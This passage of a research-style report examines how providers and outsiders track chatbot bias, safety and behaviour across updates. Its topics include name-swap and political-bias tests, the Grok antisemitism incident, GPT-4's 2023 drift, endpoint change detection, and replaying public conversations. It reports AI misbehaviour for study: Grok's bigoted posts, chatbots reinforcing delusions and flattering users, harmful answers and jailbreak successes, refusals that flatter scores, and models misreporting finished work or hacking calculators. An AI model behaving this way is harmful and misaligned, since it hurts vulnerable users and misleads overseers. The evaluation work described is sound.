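The researchers applied the test to six OpenAI models, using 1.1 million opening messages from paying ChatGPT users and GPT-4o as the grader. On a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended requests such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The newer models stayed below 1% on all 66 kinds of task. The researchers found no significant difference between groups in the accuracy or general quality of the answers.

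Four models showed roughly 3 to 12 times less bias after reinforcement learning than before it. Providers usually retrain at this stage when they update a model, so an update could plausibly undo some of that reduction. For GPT-4o mini, bias rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions, so a provider could change the amount of bias by redesigning the memory feature, without changing the model's weights.

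How far to trust the figures depends on the group. The researchers had people rate some of the same pairs, using public prompts:

| Comparison | Correlation between grader and people | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The grader is a good substitute for human raters on gender but a poor one on Hispanic names, so a flat score over time for Hispanic names would offer little reassurance. The researchers concluded that graders from other companies did not agree with people substantially better overall. However, the largest Llama model's agreement with people reached 0.69 on Hispanic names, so a provider tracking that comparison might benefit from trying more than one grader.

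Even with a perfect grader, the method would detect only how the model responds to a name. If a model gives worse answers to people who write in a certain dialect or make mistakes in English, swapping names won't show it, because the rest of the wording stays the same. The study covered only English, two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, with names drawn largely from American sources.

### How many pairs a provider needs

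Suppose harmful stereotyping rises from 0.1% to 0.2% of name pairs. With the sample-size formula used earlier for live experiments, an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires

n = 7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / 0.001² ≈ 23,500

pairs for each version. That means 47,000 answers per version, and as many calls to the grader if it sees each pair in both orders.

The true requirement is somewhat larger, because the score is a difference between two rates. If F is the share of pairs that follow the stereotype and R the share that go against it, the variance of the result for one pair is F + R − (F − R)². In GPT-4o mini's answers, R was about a tenth of F, which raises the requirement to about 28,500. Random grader mistakes raise it more, because they add noise even if they go equally often in both directions and cancel out of the average. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless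 pairs would raise it to roughly 185,000.

Testing the tasks where bias is most common takes far fewer pairs. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in stories takes only about 2,300 pairs per version. A provider could run the story test after every update and the large random sample a few times a year, each time with fresh opening messages sent through the live product. It could plot the results of both on control charts like those for factual errors.

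### The name test in later system cards

OpenAI has since turned the study into a smaller test with over 600 prompts. In each conversation the user gives a name, the model greets them, and the user then makes a request such as asking for a fairy tale. OpenAI published these scores in April 2026, in the card for GPT-5.5:

| Model | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
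| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

These scores are useful for comparing models with each other, but they don't measure how often bias appears in ordinary use. OpenAI chose prompts on which GPT-4o mini had shown a lot of bias, describes them as ten times as difficult as normal traffic, and divides the result by ten. Even after that division, GPT-5.5's score of about 1.1% is more than ten times the rate that the 2024 study found in random chats. Newer models could have become that much worse, but the more likely explanation is that the prompts are far more than ten times as hard as normal traffic.

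GPT-5.5 scored 27% worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI says the new score is within the older model's confidence interval, which is plausible for a test of this size. If each of 600 prompts supplies one independent pair, the gap is about 1.4 standard errors. But a test this small would reliably detect only a rise of about 60% or more from GPT-5.4's level.

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 and showed the results in a chart. It still used GPT-4o as the grader, which helps keep the grading consistent.

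### When refusals improve the score

Eloundou and colleagues point out that a chatbot that never responds has zero name bias. A model that refuses more often moves in that direction. If it refuses a request under both names, the two answers are alike and the grader finds no stereotype. With a refusal rate r, and a share b of biased pairs among those it answers, the measured score is

(1 − r) × b

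Suppose an update makes a model much more cautious, and the stories it does write become more stereotyped:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Pairs refused | 0 | 5,000 |
| Biased pairs | 200 | 150 |
| Measured bias | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Bias among answered pairs | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The published score would improve by 25%, even though a user who got a story would be 50% more likely to get a biased one. During 2023, GPT-4 became less likely to answer opinion questions, which could have distorted a bias score in the same way.

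Reporting the refusal rate next to the score solves part of the problem. Averaging over only the answered pairs can also mislead, because a model that starts refusing the most sensitive requests will score better without changing any of its other answers. The safest comparison uses only requests that both versions answered. A provider should separately count pairs in which the model refused the request with one name and helped with the other, because a grader looking for stereotypes might miss this plainly unequal treatment.

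### OpenAI's test of political bias

A name swap works as a test for bias because most people agree that a story shouldn't depend on the user's name. Bias is harder to evaluate in answers to political questions, because the wording of a question often reveals a view and a good answer has to respond to that wording.

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers took 100 topics from US party platforms and cultural debates. They wrote five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the army isn't stopping it. The researchers also wrote reference answers to show what they considered objective.

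GPT-5 Thinking then graded each response from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, looking for five faults:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint, for instance by putting their words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** echoing and amplifying the user's political stance.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** emphasising one side where several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for only one.
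- **Political refusals:** declining a political question without a good reason.

The last item guards against the refusal problem, since a model can't earn a perfect score by keeping silent.

The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, so a provider using this test should track how far its model is from those answers rather than expect a score of zero.

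OpenAI also graded a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure could be low mainly because people seldom ask slanted political questions. If one response in 100 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% could mean that up to 1% of political responses were biased. If one in 1,000 did, it could be up to 10%. The rate within political conversations would be much more useful for tracking bias, particularly around an election, when these conversations make up a larger share of traffic.

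### Who decides what is neutral

OpenAI wrote the definition of bias, the questions and the reference answers, and graded the responses with its own GPT-5 Thinking, which was also one of the models being compared. The grader may have favoured answers that resembled its own, in which case part of the 30% improvement would be an artefact. Regrading the same answers with another company's model would be a simple way to check.

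Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, objected that the document talks of objectivity but shows something different when read closely. The list of faults supports this, since most of them concern the model's manner, meaning whether it flatters, scolds or claims opinions. Only asymmetric coverage concerns the balance of what it tells people. The combined score also does not show the direction of bias, so a model that leaned left on every topic could score the same as one that leaned left on half and right on the other half. Most people would call only the first model politically biased.

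To its credit, OpenAI published enough of its definitions and examples for critics to make these arguments, and it reports that it held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum. A company needs a working definition of bias to detect changes between versions, and even a flawed definition can be useful for this if it stays the same.

Since February 2025, Anthropic has reported political-bias results for each of its models using a method it calls "Paired Prompts". The method compares a model's responses to requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, much as a name swap compares two users. It doesn't require a definition of a neutral answer, only agreement that both sides deserve equal treatment. That agreement is easier to reach, but equal treatment isn't always right when the evidence favours one side. Two equally unhelpful refusals would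 also look even-handed, so refusals must be counted separately here too.

Another way to track bias is to ask the public. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, and two coauthors, in which people judged how popular models discussed contentious topics. Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant, and the researchers found that prompting could make many models more neutral. Because both parties reported the same slant, partisanship can't easily explain the result, even though people's own politics affect what they perceive as slanted. The prompting result also means that a provider could quickly change a model's apparent politics by editing its standing instructions.

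### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a series of antisemitic public replies on Musk's social network, X, and called itself "MechaHitler". This is the clearest case of an update causing bigoted output, and the update did not involve a new model.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated code "upstream" of the bot, which prepares what the model receives. The update unexpectedly added outdated instructions. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, the instructions made the bot susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, and the underlying language model was not involved.

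xAI had also been editing Grok's instructions deliberately. Fortune (2025) reported that on the same Monday the company changed the system prompt to tell Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" statements if it could substantiate them. It isn't clear how this edit relates to the outdated instructions that xAI blamed.

Grok's replies on X are public, but the faulty code still ran for 16 hours before xAI paused the replies. The same fault might have lasted longer in private chats, since each user would have seen only their own conversations.

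A check before release would have needed four things, none of them expensive:

- **A trigger that covers code and instructions.** A rule based on compute or on changes to the weights would have let this update through.
- **The complete input.** Someone who read only the intended system prompt would not have found instructions that other code added later. The test has to run through the same path as live traffic.
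- **Hostile threads.** The fault depended on the posts around the question, so polite questions on their own might have produced normal answers. If Grok had gone wrong in just 5% of extremist threads, 60 of them would have given a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
- **Authority to stop the release.** Two months earlier, xAI had said that an employee got around its code review before Grok began making false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans. A check that staff can skip offers little protection.

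After the old instructions were removed, xAI found two further faults in Grok 4, its newest model, according to a statement quoted in Willison (2025). When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" posts and picked up the name from them. When asked what it thought, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to match the company's views. xAI adjusted the prompts again, telling the model to rely on its own analysis. Any fixed test would struggle to catch the surname fault, because the web page that caused it did not exist a week earlier. OpenAI's political evaluation would not cover this kind of fault either, because it excludes behaviour tied to web search.

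### Four months of election questions

People outside xAI could notice Grok's posts without a statistical test, but finding smaller changes requires asking the same questions repeatedly. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) did this from July 23 to November 12, 2024, in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, sometimes adding a phrase such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am a Republican". They sent most of the resulting 12,000-plus prompts almost daily to 12 models, all older than those in use today.

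The design separates changes in the model from changes in the world. Some questions, such as how the election process works, had answers that the campaign should not affect, while others asked about current events. The researchers also added 32 questions on mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. If a model's election answers changed while its answers to these added questions stayed the same, the provider had probably altered something specific to elections.

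To compare thousands of free-form answers, the researchers used a program that turns each one into a list of 384 numbers, an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then measured how far each day's answer u was from the average answer v to the same question:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A distance of zero means the two point in the same direction. A sudden, lasting shift suggests that something changed in the service.

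The researchers found three such shifts. On October 2, GPT-4o's answers changed because OpenAI had pointed the name at a newer version, which shows that outsiders can detect an alias update from answers alone. The shifts on September 3 and September 24 have no known cause. The September 3 shift appeared in several models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers had requested as a dated snapshot. It seems unlikely that two competitors would change their models on the same day. The researchers also switched to a different Perplexity model on that date, so another change in their own setup may have caused the shift, though they don't suggest this.

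Most of the changes were mild. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from writing that vote shares were impossible to predict accurately to apologising that it could not predict them. On September 24 it replaced a remark about Kamala Harris's "net unfavorable rating" with a softer one about the challenges she faced in public perception. Embeddings can show that the wording changed but not whether the new answer is fairer, so someone still has to read the answers from before and after a shift. Measurement problems can also look like shifts. The researchers cut every response off after 128 tokens, and an apparent change in the web-connected GPT-4o in mid-October may reflect more answers being cut short.

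Telling a model about the user changed its answers in every case. Gemini 1.0 Pro was the most sensitive and GPT-4 was usually the least, while GPT-4o reacted strongly to party affiliation in particular. When asked about health care as a political issue, Claude 3.5 Sonnet told a self-described Republican more about limiting government and lowering costs, and a Democrat more about expanding access. The two answers gave similar facts in a different order and with different emphasis. Models also vary a little from day to day with the same prompt, so part of any measured difference is noise. The researchers used the plain questions about election procedure as a baseline for this noise.

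Refusals also complicated these results. The researchers asked models which candidate best fitted each of 27 descriptions, such as "trustworthy" and "divisive". For every trait, at least 40% of the scoring weight went to "other" or "unsure". The researchers removed these answers before comparing the candidates, so the finding that models linked Donald Trump with "divisive" and Harris with "compassionate" describes only the remaining weight. An update could shift those scores by changing only which questions a model refused.

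Refusing a direct question doesn't necessarily remove the lean behind it. Many models would not predict the winner but would predict exit polls, and the researchers worked backwards from those. If a model expects 60% of Trump voters, 20% of Harris voters and 36% of all voters to give a certain answer, it implies that Trump's share x satisfies

0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.36

so x is 40%. The implied winner changed from one exit-poll question to the next, which makes the method a poor forecast. It does show that a provider can block the obvious question and leave related ones open, and a monitor that asks only the obvious one will record a neutral refusal every day.

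Cen and colleagues used developer interfaces because the public chatbots limited how many questions they could ask and adapted to past conversations. The results may therefore differ from what voters saw. The researchers spent about $33,500, on top of $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, which a university or a newspaper could afford. They chose breadth over depth because nobody can later question a model as it was on a past date, and they published all the answers for others to analyse.

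## Checking a deployed model from outside the company

Most people who depend on a chatbot can't see the company's production traffic, its unreleased versions or its filters. A regulator, newspaper or business customer can still ask the same questions again and again and notice when the answers change, provided they start before the update:

1. Write a set of prompts and don't change it. Keep some of them unpublished, because a provider could train on the published ones.
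2. Send the whole set on a schedule, for instance every week.
3. With each answer, store the date, the exact model name, the company that served it and whether it came from the API or the chat product. Store the settings too, such as the system prompt, the thinking time and the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.
4. Now and then, send the set twice on the same day and count how often the two answers disagree.
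5. Compare each round with the first one as well as with the last, and read the answers that changed.

Step 4 is the outsider's version of Kaplan's null test. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put 1,506 opinion-poll questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, and 27% of the answers changed. They also ran each version twice to measure chance variation. The March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Chance can therefore explain at most about a quarter of the 27%. If the June version's answers had differed between runs on 27% of the questions, the comparison would have shown nothing about the update.

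### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The same study is the best-known outside test of an update, mainly because of its results for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues compared two dated snapshots, so they were measuring the effect of a version change that OpenAI had made openly. These are the main results in the revised version of the paper:

| Task for GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84% | 51% |
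| Counting "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| The same questions inside a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia searches | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Three of the rows measure the model's willingness to answer, not its ability. The model wasn't supposed to answer the 100 sensitive questions, so the fall in its answer rate from 21% to 5% is an improvement in safety, as is its stronger resistance to the jailbreak. However, the June version explained its refusals less, often giving a one-line apology instead of a paragraph of reasons. On opinion questions, it mostly replied that it had no personal opinions, which some users would prefer.

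GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell by only 4.2 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to 8.2% of the answers could have gone from right to wrong, and up to 4.0% from wrong to right. A company that had checked the March version's answers one by one would have had to check them again. Some of the changes may be due to chance, but the published self-disagreement rates don't show how many, because they are for GPT-3.5 on opinion questions.

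### Whether GPT-4 got worse

In the first version of the paper, from July 2023, GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers fell further, from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". Many users already believed that GPT-4 had declined, and some suspected OpenAI of making it worse to save money. OpenAI denied degrading the model, but in a blog update of July 20, quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, it accepted that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse".

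In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They ran the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version labeled nearly all of those prime as well, while the June version labeled nearly everything composite. In most cases, neither version checked for divisors. The March version would list the right divisors to try and then state, without doing any division, that none of them worked.

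Chen and colleagues then added composite numbers to their test and got the 84% and 51% in the table. A model that answers "composite" almost every time would score about 51%, the June figure. If half the numbers are prime, and the model gets 2.4% of the primes and all of the composites right, its score is (2.4 + 100)/2, or 51.2%.

The March figure is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding. Scores of 97.6% on the primes and 84% overall would mean about 70% on the composites, well above the near-zero score they describe. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5, so a model could identify that share of a random selection from the last digit alone. The March version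 may have done this and answered "prime" for the rest.

Rechecking also changed the result for code. Chen and colleagues sent each program to the website LeetCode, which accepted 52% of the March version's programs and 10% of the June version's. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which make it easier to read in a chat window but stop it from running. After the researchers removed everything except the code, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. With only 50 problems, the difference between 52% and 70% is 1.9 standard errors if the runs are treated as separate samples, so the June version may not have been better at programming, but there is no sign that it was worse.

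A formatting problem can also make an update look good. In March, GPT-4 scored 1.2% on the questions that need several searches, partly because it didn't always write commands in the format the search program required. In one case the model had found the right answer, but the program returned an error message. Part of the rise to 37.8% therefore probably comes from better-formatted commands. A tester can avoid both mistakes by marking every answer twice, once as delivered and once after removing the formatting.

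Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's capabilities, which come from its long initial training, and its behaviour, which later fine-tuning can change cheaply. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost any capability. In slides from October 2023, they summed up their finding as "Slightly different prompts needed to elicit capability" (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023).

The results on counting happy numbers in a range, which Chen and colleagues added in the revision, fit this reading, although the decline is more serious. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the March version scored 83.6% and the June version 35.2%. Without that request they scored 27% and 32%. The request raised the score by 57 points in March but only 3 in June, because the June version usually did not follow it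 and answered that there was one happy number in the range. The June version may well still have been able to work out the answer, but the standard way of getting it to do so no longer worked.

Neither "GPT-4 got worse" nor "nothing was lost" is a good summary of the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of capability would, since people have built working prompts and products around the old behaviour. The more useful lesson for an evaluator is that a test set in which every correct answer is "yes" can't distinguish a model that knows more from one that says "yes" more often.

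### The API and the chat product

Chen and colleagues used the API, as most outside testers do, because a program can send it thousands of prompts. But most people use the chat product, where the provider adds its own system prompt, filters, tools and routing. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes.

One study tested whether ChatGPT encourages delusional or conspiratorial thinking. It used 14 opening messages: five from someone showing signs of mania or psychosis, five about conspiracies and four on topics such as AI consciousness. In one, the user has slept for two hours and says that lifts are stopping on the floors they think of. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played an open-minded user who was willing to be led into delusion but wouldn't start it. The study ran each opening message with both GPT-4o and GPT-5, through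 the API and on the ChatGPT website, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants copied every message by hand for the website conversations.

Two assistants marked each reply for four bad behaviours (such as flattery and reinforcing a delusion) and four good ones (such as disagreeing and suggesting outside help), with a strength from 1 to 3 for every instance. These are the average totals per reply, with standard errors in brackets:

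| | Bad behaviours | Good behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than in ChatGPT. The API version showed more bad behaviours, by about 2.7 standard errors, and the ChatGPT version suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 looked better through the API, but given the published errors, the differences could be due to chance (0.4 standard errors for bad behaviours and 1.8 for good ones). Someone who tested only the API would have concluded that moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut bad behaviours by 85%. In ChatGPT the cut was 69%, which is still a large improvement.

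According to OpenAI's documentation, both API names point to the models used in ChatGPT, so the difference probably comes from the system around the model. One possible cause is the router that can move a sensitive conversation to another model, since OpenAI does not indicate that the router works in the API.

The study is small, and the assistants often disagreed. Their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41 overall, 0.68 for suggesting help, and only 0.09 for harmful advice, which makes the harmful advice scores close to useless on their own. The main comparisons still give the same results with either assistant's scores or with GPT-5's.

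Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results on the same 14 prompts from mid-August. The alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good in August, but by October the good outweighed the bad by a similar factor. GPT-5 graded all the responses in this comparison. Results for GPT-4o hardly changed over the same weeks, so a difference in the set-up or the grader is unlikely to explain the shift.

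Kirgis and colleagues present the reversal as a warning that a tested model can change while its name stays the same. That is true, but this change may not have been hidden. This alias follows the version in ChatGPT, which received OpenAI's update on emotional distress on October 3. Besides the mental health gains described earlier, OpenAI reported better resistance to jailbreaks in all four categories it tested. If the October tests came after the 3rd, the researchers independently confirmed that the update worked. They couldn't have known this at the time, because OpenAI hadn't yet published its addendum.

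Testing both routes side by side is slower but feasible. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) did this for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and treated the difference in results as the safety that the consumer product adds. Of 420 multi-turn attacks, 145 (35%) ended with the system producing the harmful content in full. This pooled rate depends on which products are included, so tracking each product's rate separately is more useful.

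### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address where a program sends requests to a particular model. Statistical tests can show whether two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, give answers from the same distribution. These tests work without a marking scheme, so they can detect changes that nobody thought to write a prompt to test for.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from both sources and line them up token by token, or character by character when an API doesn't return tokens. If k is the number of positions at which two answers match, the distance between the sources is

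distance = average k within source A + average k within source B − 2 × average k between A and B

Suppose two answers from A match at 20 positions out of 50 on average, two answers from B also match at 20, and an answer from A matches one from B at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14, or 12. If the two sources were identical, it would be about zero. To test whether chance could explain a distance of 12, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If only 4 of 1,000 shuffles give 12 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

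With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, this test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to reduce computing costs. It could also use answers to prompts about Wikipedia articles to detect fine-tuning on computer code. This helps outsiders, who seldom know what a provider has trained on.

Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, when chance alone would have produced a false alarm at fewer than one. Each test cost less than a dollar. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

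A customer who wants to check an endpoint every hour needs an even cheaper method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that uses the probabilities some APIs return for the most likely next tokens. It sends the single letter "x" every hour and compares the average probabilities over successive 24-hour periods. This costs 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. In controlled experiments, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

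Researchers followed 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. They found none at OpenAI, where they monitored 19 endpoints for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three used earlier for rare faults, OpenAI's rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year (3/6.9). The researchers asked four companies about suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

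Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method that needs only the model's text output. They did so because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned probabilities. The method uses prompts for which two candidates for the first word of the response are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero the model should always choose the likelier word, but when two are nearly tied, small variations in the hardware can lead it to choose either. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing.

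They used five such prompts per endpoint and collected three answers to each. When two answers are equally likely, all three samples will match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so they averaged over the prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days, they detected changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one.

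A dishonest provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends one request in ten, the average difference in answers is a tenth of what it would be if it sent them all, and a test that compares averages needs about a hundred times as many answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) presents a test designed for this situation. According to the summary in *DiFR* (2025), the tester takes one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a trusted copy of the model, then ranks them by probability. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. The test requires a copy of the weights, so outside testers can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

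All these tests detect a new compiler as readily as new training, and the differences they detect may not matter to users. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two endpoints explained only 39% of the variation in how far their scores on a programming test differed. When a test detects a change, it makes sense to run the full set of prompts on safety, facts and bias that day, while the answers from just before the change are still a fair comparison.

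### A silent update inferred from eight runs

In June 2026, Liu Zewen of Qilu Institute of Technology reported that OpenAI had changed a dated snapshot, which is supposed to stay fixed, without announcing it. If the report is correct, it would undermine the most common advice to developers.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied how one model's preferences shape another's behavior. A program chooses among 11 styles of answering, GPT-4o compares the result with a standard answer, and the program then uses the winning styles more often. Liu trained the program on one kind of task and then on a second, and compared its final choice of styles with the choice it developed when trained on the second kind alone. A score of zero on this comparison means that the first round of training had no effect on the final choice.

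In May, eight runs using the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" scored between 0.74 and 1.74. In June, eight runs using the same snapshot name all scored exactly zero. Liu calculated a p-value below 0.0001 and called a silent update "the only plausible explanation".

The p-value shows that the two batches differ, but not why. There are at least two other explanations. Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, api2d, in both months. A reseller can send requests to a different model or alter them while the model name in the request stays the same.

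The zeros also look suspicious. The program picks styles partly at random, so a model with changed preferences should still produce small, uneven scores. Instead, all eight runs scored exactly zero, as they would if the program had never updated its habits, for instance because it couldn't read GPT-4o's replies. Liu excluded another all-zero GPT-4o result from the paper as a "data artifact".

On June 27 Liu repeated the experiment through a second reseller, DMXAPI, and the effect returned at about its May strength. A silent update could explain all three results only if OpenAI had changed the snapshot and changed it back within weeks, or had served different versions to different resellers. A fault at the first reseller or in the program is a simpler explanation. Liu describes the June 27 run in one place as a replication on the official API, but says elsewhere that no official replication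 was attempted.

It matters which company hosts a model. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in this snapshot at OpenAI between June and December 2025, but did detect one in GPT-4o served by Microsoft's Azure. Those records are from 2025, so they can't rule out a change in 2026. Liu could have settled the question on the day the zeros appeared by sending a few dozen prompts to the reseller and directly to OpenAI, and keeping the raw replies.

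### GPT-5 and GPT-4o on 120 harmful prompts

Outside safety tests often reach the public as a single comparison. In October 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 was more dangerous than GPT-4o, the model it had replaced. According to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, the group sent each model 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. It judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful and 52 of GPT-4o's.

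MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarised the finding as "significantly more harmful responses", and Landymore, in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds*, treated the matter as settled. In the statistical sense the difference isn't significant on these totals. The rates are 52.5% and 43.3%, so

z = (0.525 − 0.433) / √(0.525 × 0.475/120 + 0.433 × 0.567/120) ≈ 1.4

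which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3 points in GPT-5's favour to 22 points against it.

A paired test would be more powerful, but it needs the number of prompts on which the verdict changed, which the group could count from its own data. The exact McNemar test would give a significant result only if 25 or fewer verdicts changed, for instance if 18 got worse and 7 got better. An unpaired test would have needed about 460 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

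The count also depends on what the group treats as harmful. The group blamed the result on OpenAI's move from flat refusals to "safe completion". A grader who regards any partial help on these subjects as harmful will count such answers as harmful, while one who asks whether the answer made things worse for the person may not. GPT-5's own rate is a more robust finding than its comparison with GPT-4o. About half of its answers to these prompts were harmful by the group's standard, with an interval of roughly 44% to 61%, and this would be worrying even if GPT-4o had done no better.

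### Replaying public conversations

An outsider can't use hard prompts to estimate how often a fault occurs in ordinary use. Deployment simulation can produce that estimate, but it relies on private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tried it instead with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

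Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each of about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 faults in those replies with the real rates in ChatGPT. The average error was a factor of 3.6. OpenAI's main paper on deployment simulation, which used fewer models, reports an average error of a factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with private data.

This is better than one might expect, given that the conversations are two to three years old and two thirds of them have at most two user messages. An outsider who measures a fault at 20 per 100,000 replies can guess that the true rate is probably between 8 and 50. That is enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to notice that an update has doubled the rate. Individual forecasts can be much further off, since the range that covers 95% of them extends to a factor of 11.

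When comparing versions, the models' ranking matters more than each model's exact rate of bad behavior. Within each category, the models' ranking on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use, so a tester would often, but not always, correctly identify the worse of two models. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to real use, although the original conversations could not have contained anything like it.

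The method did badly on the six faults most closely connected with agents and tools, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work. Its errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the other faults. Few people in 2023 gave a chatbot long tasks with tools, so a model seldom had the chance to commit these faults in the old conversations.

An outsider would also face two difficulties that OpenAI's researchers didn't. First, outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to recognise without seeing the reasoning. The second, potentially larger difficulty is that an outsider would have to use the API, while Sheahan and Carroll's replays went through OpenAI's full set of safety systems. If the API differs from ChatGPT as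 much as Kirgis and colleagues found for GPT-4o, the published error rates are too optimistic for anyone outside OpenAI.

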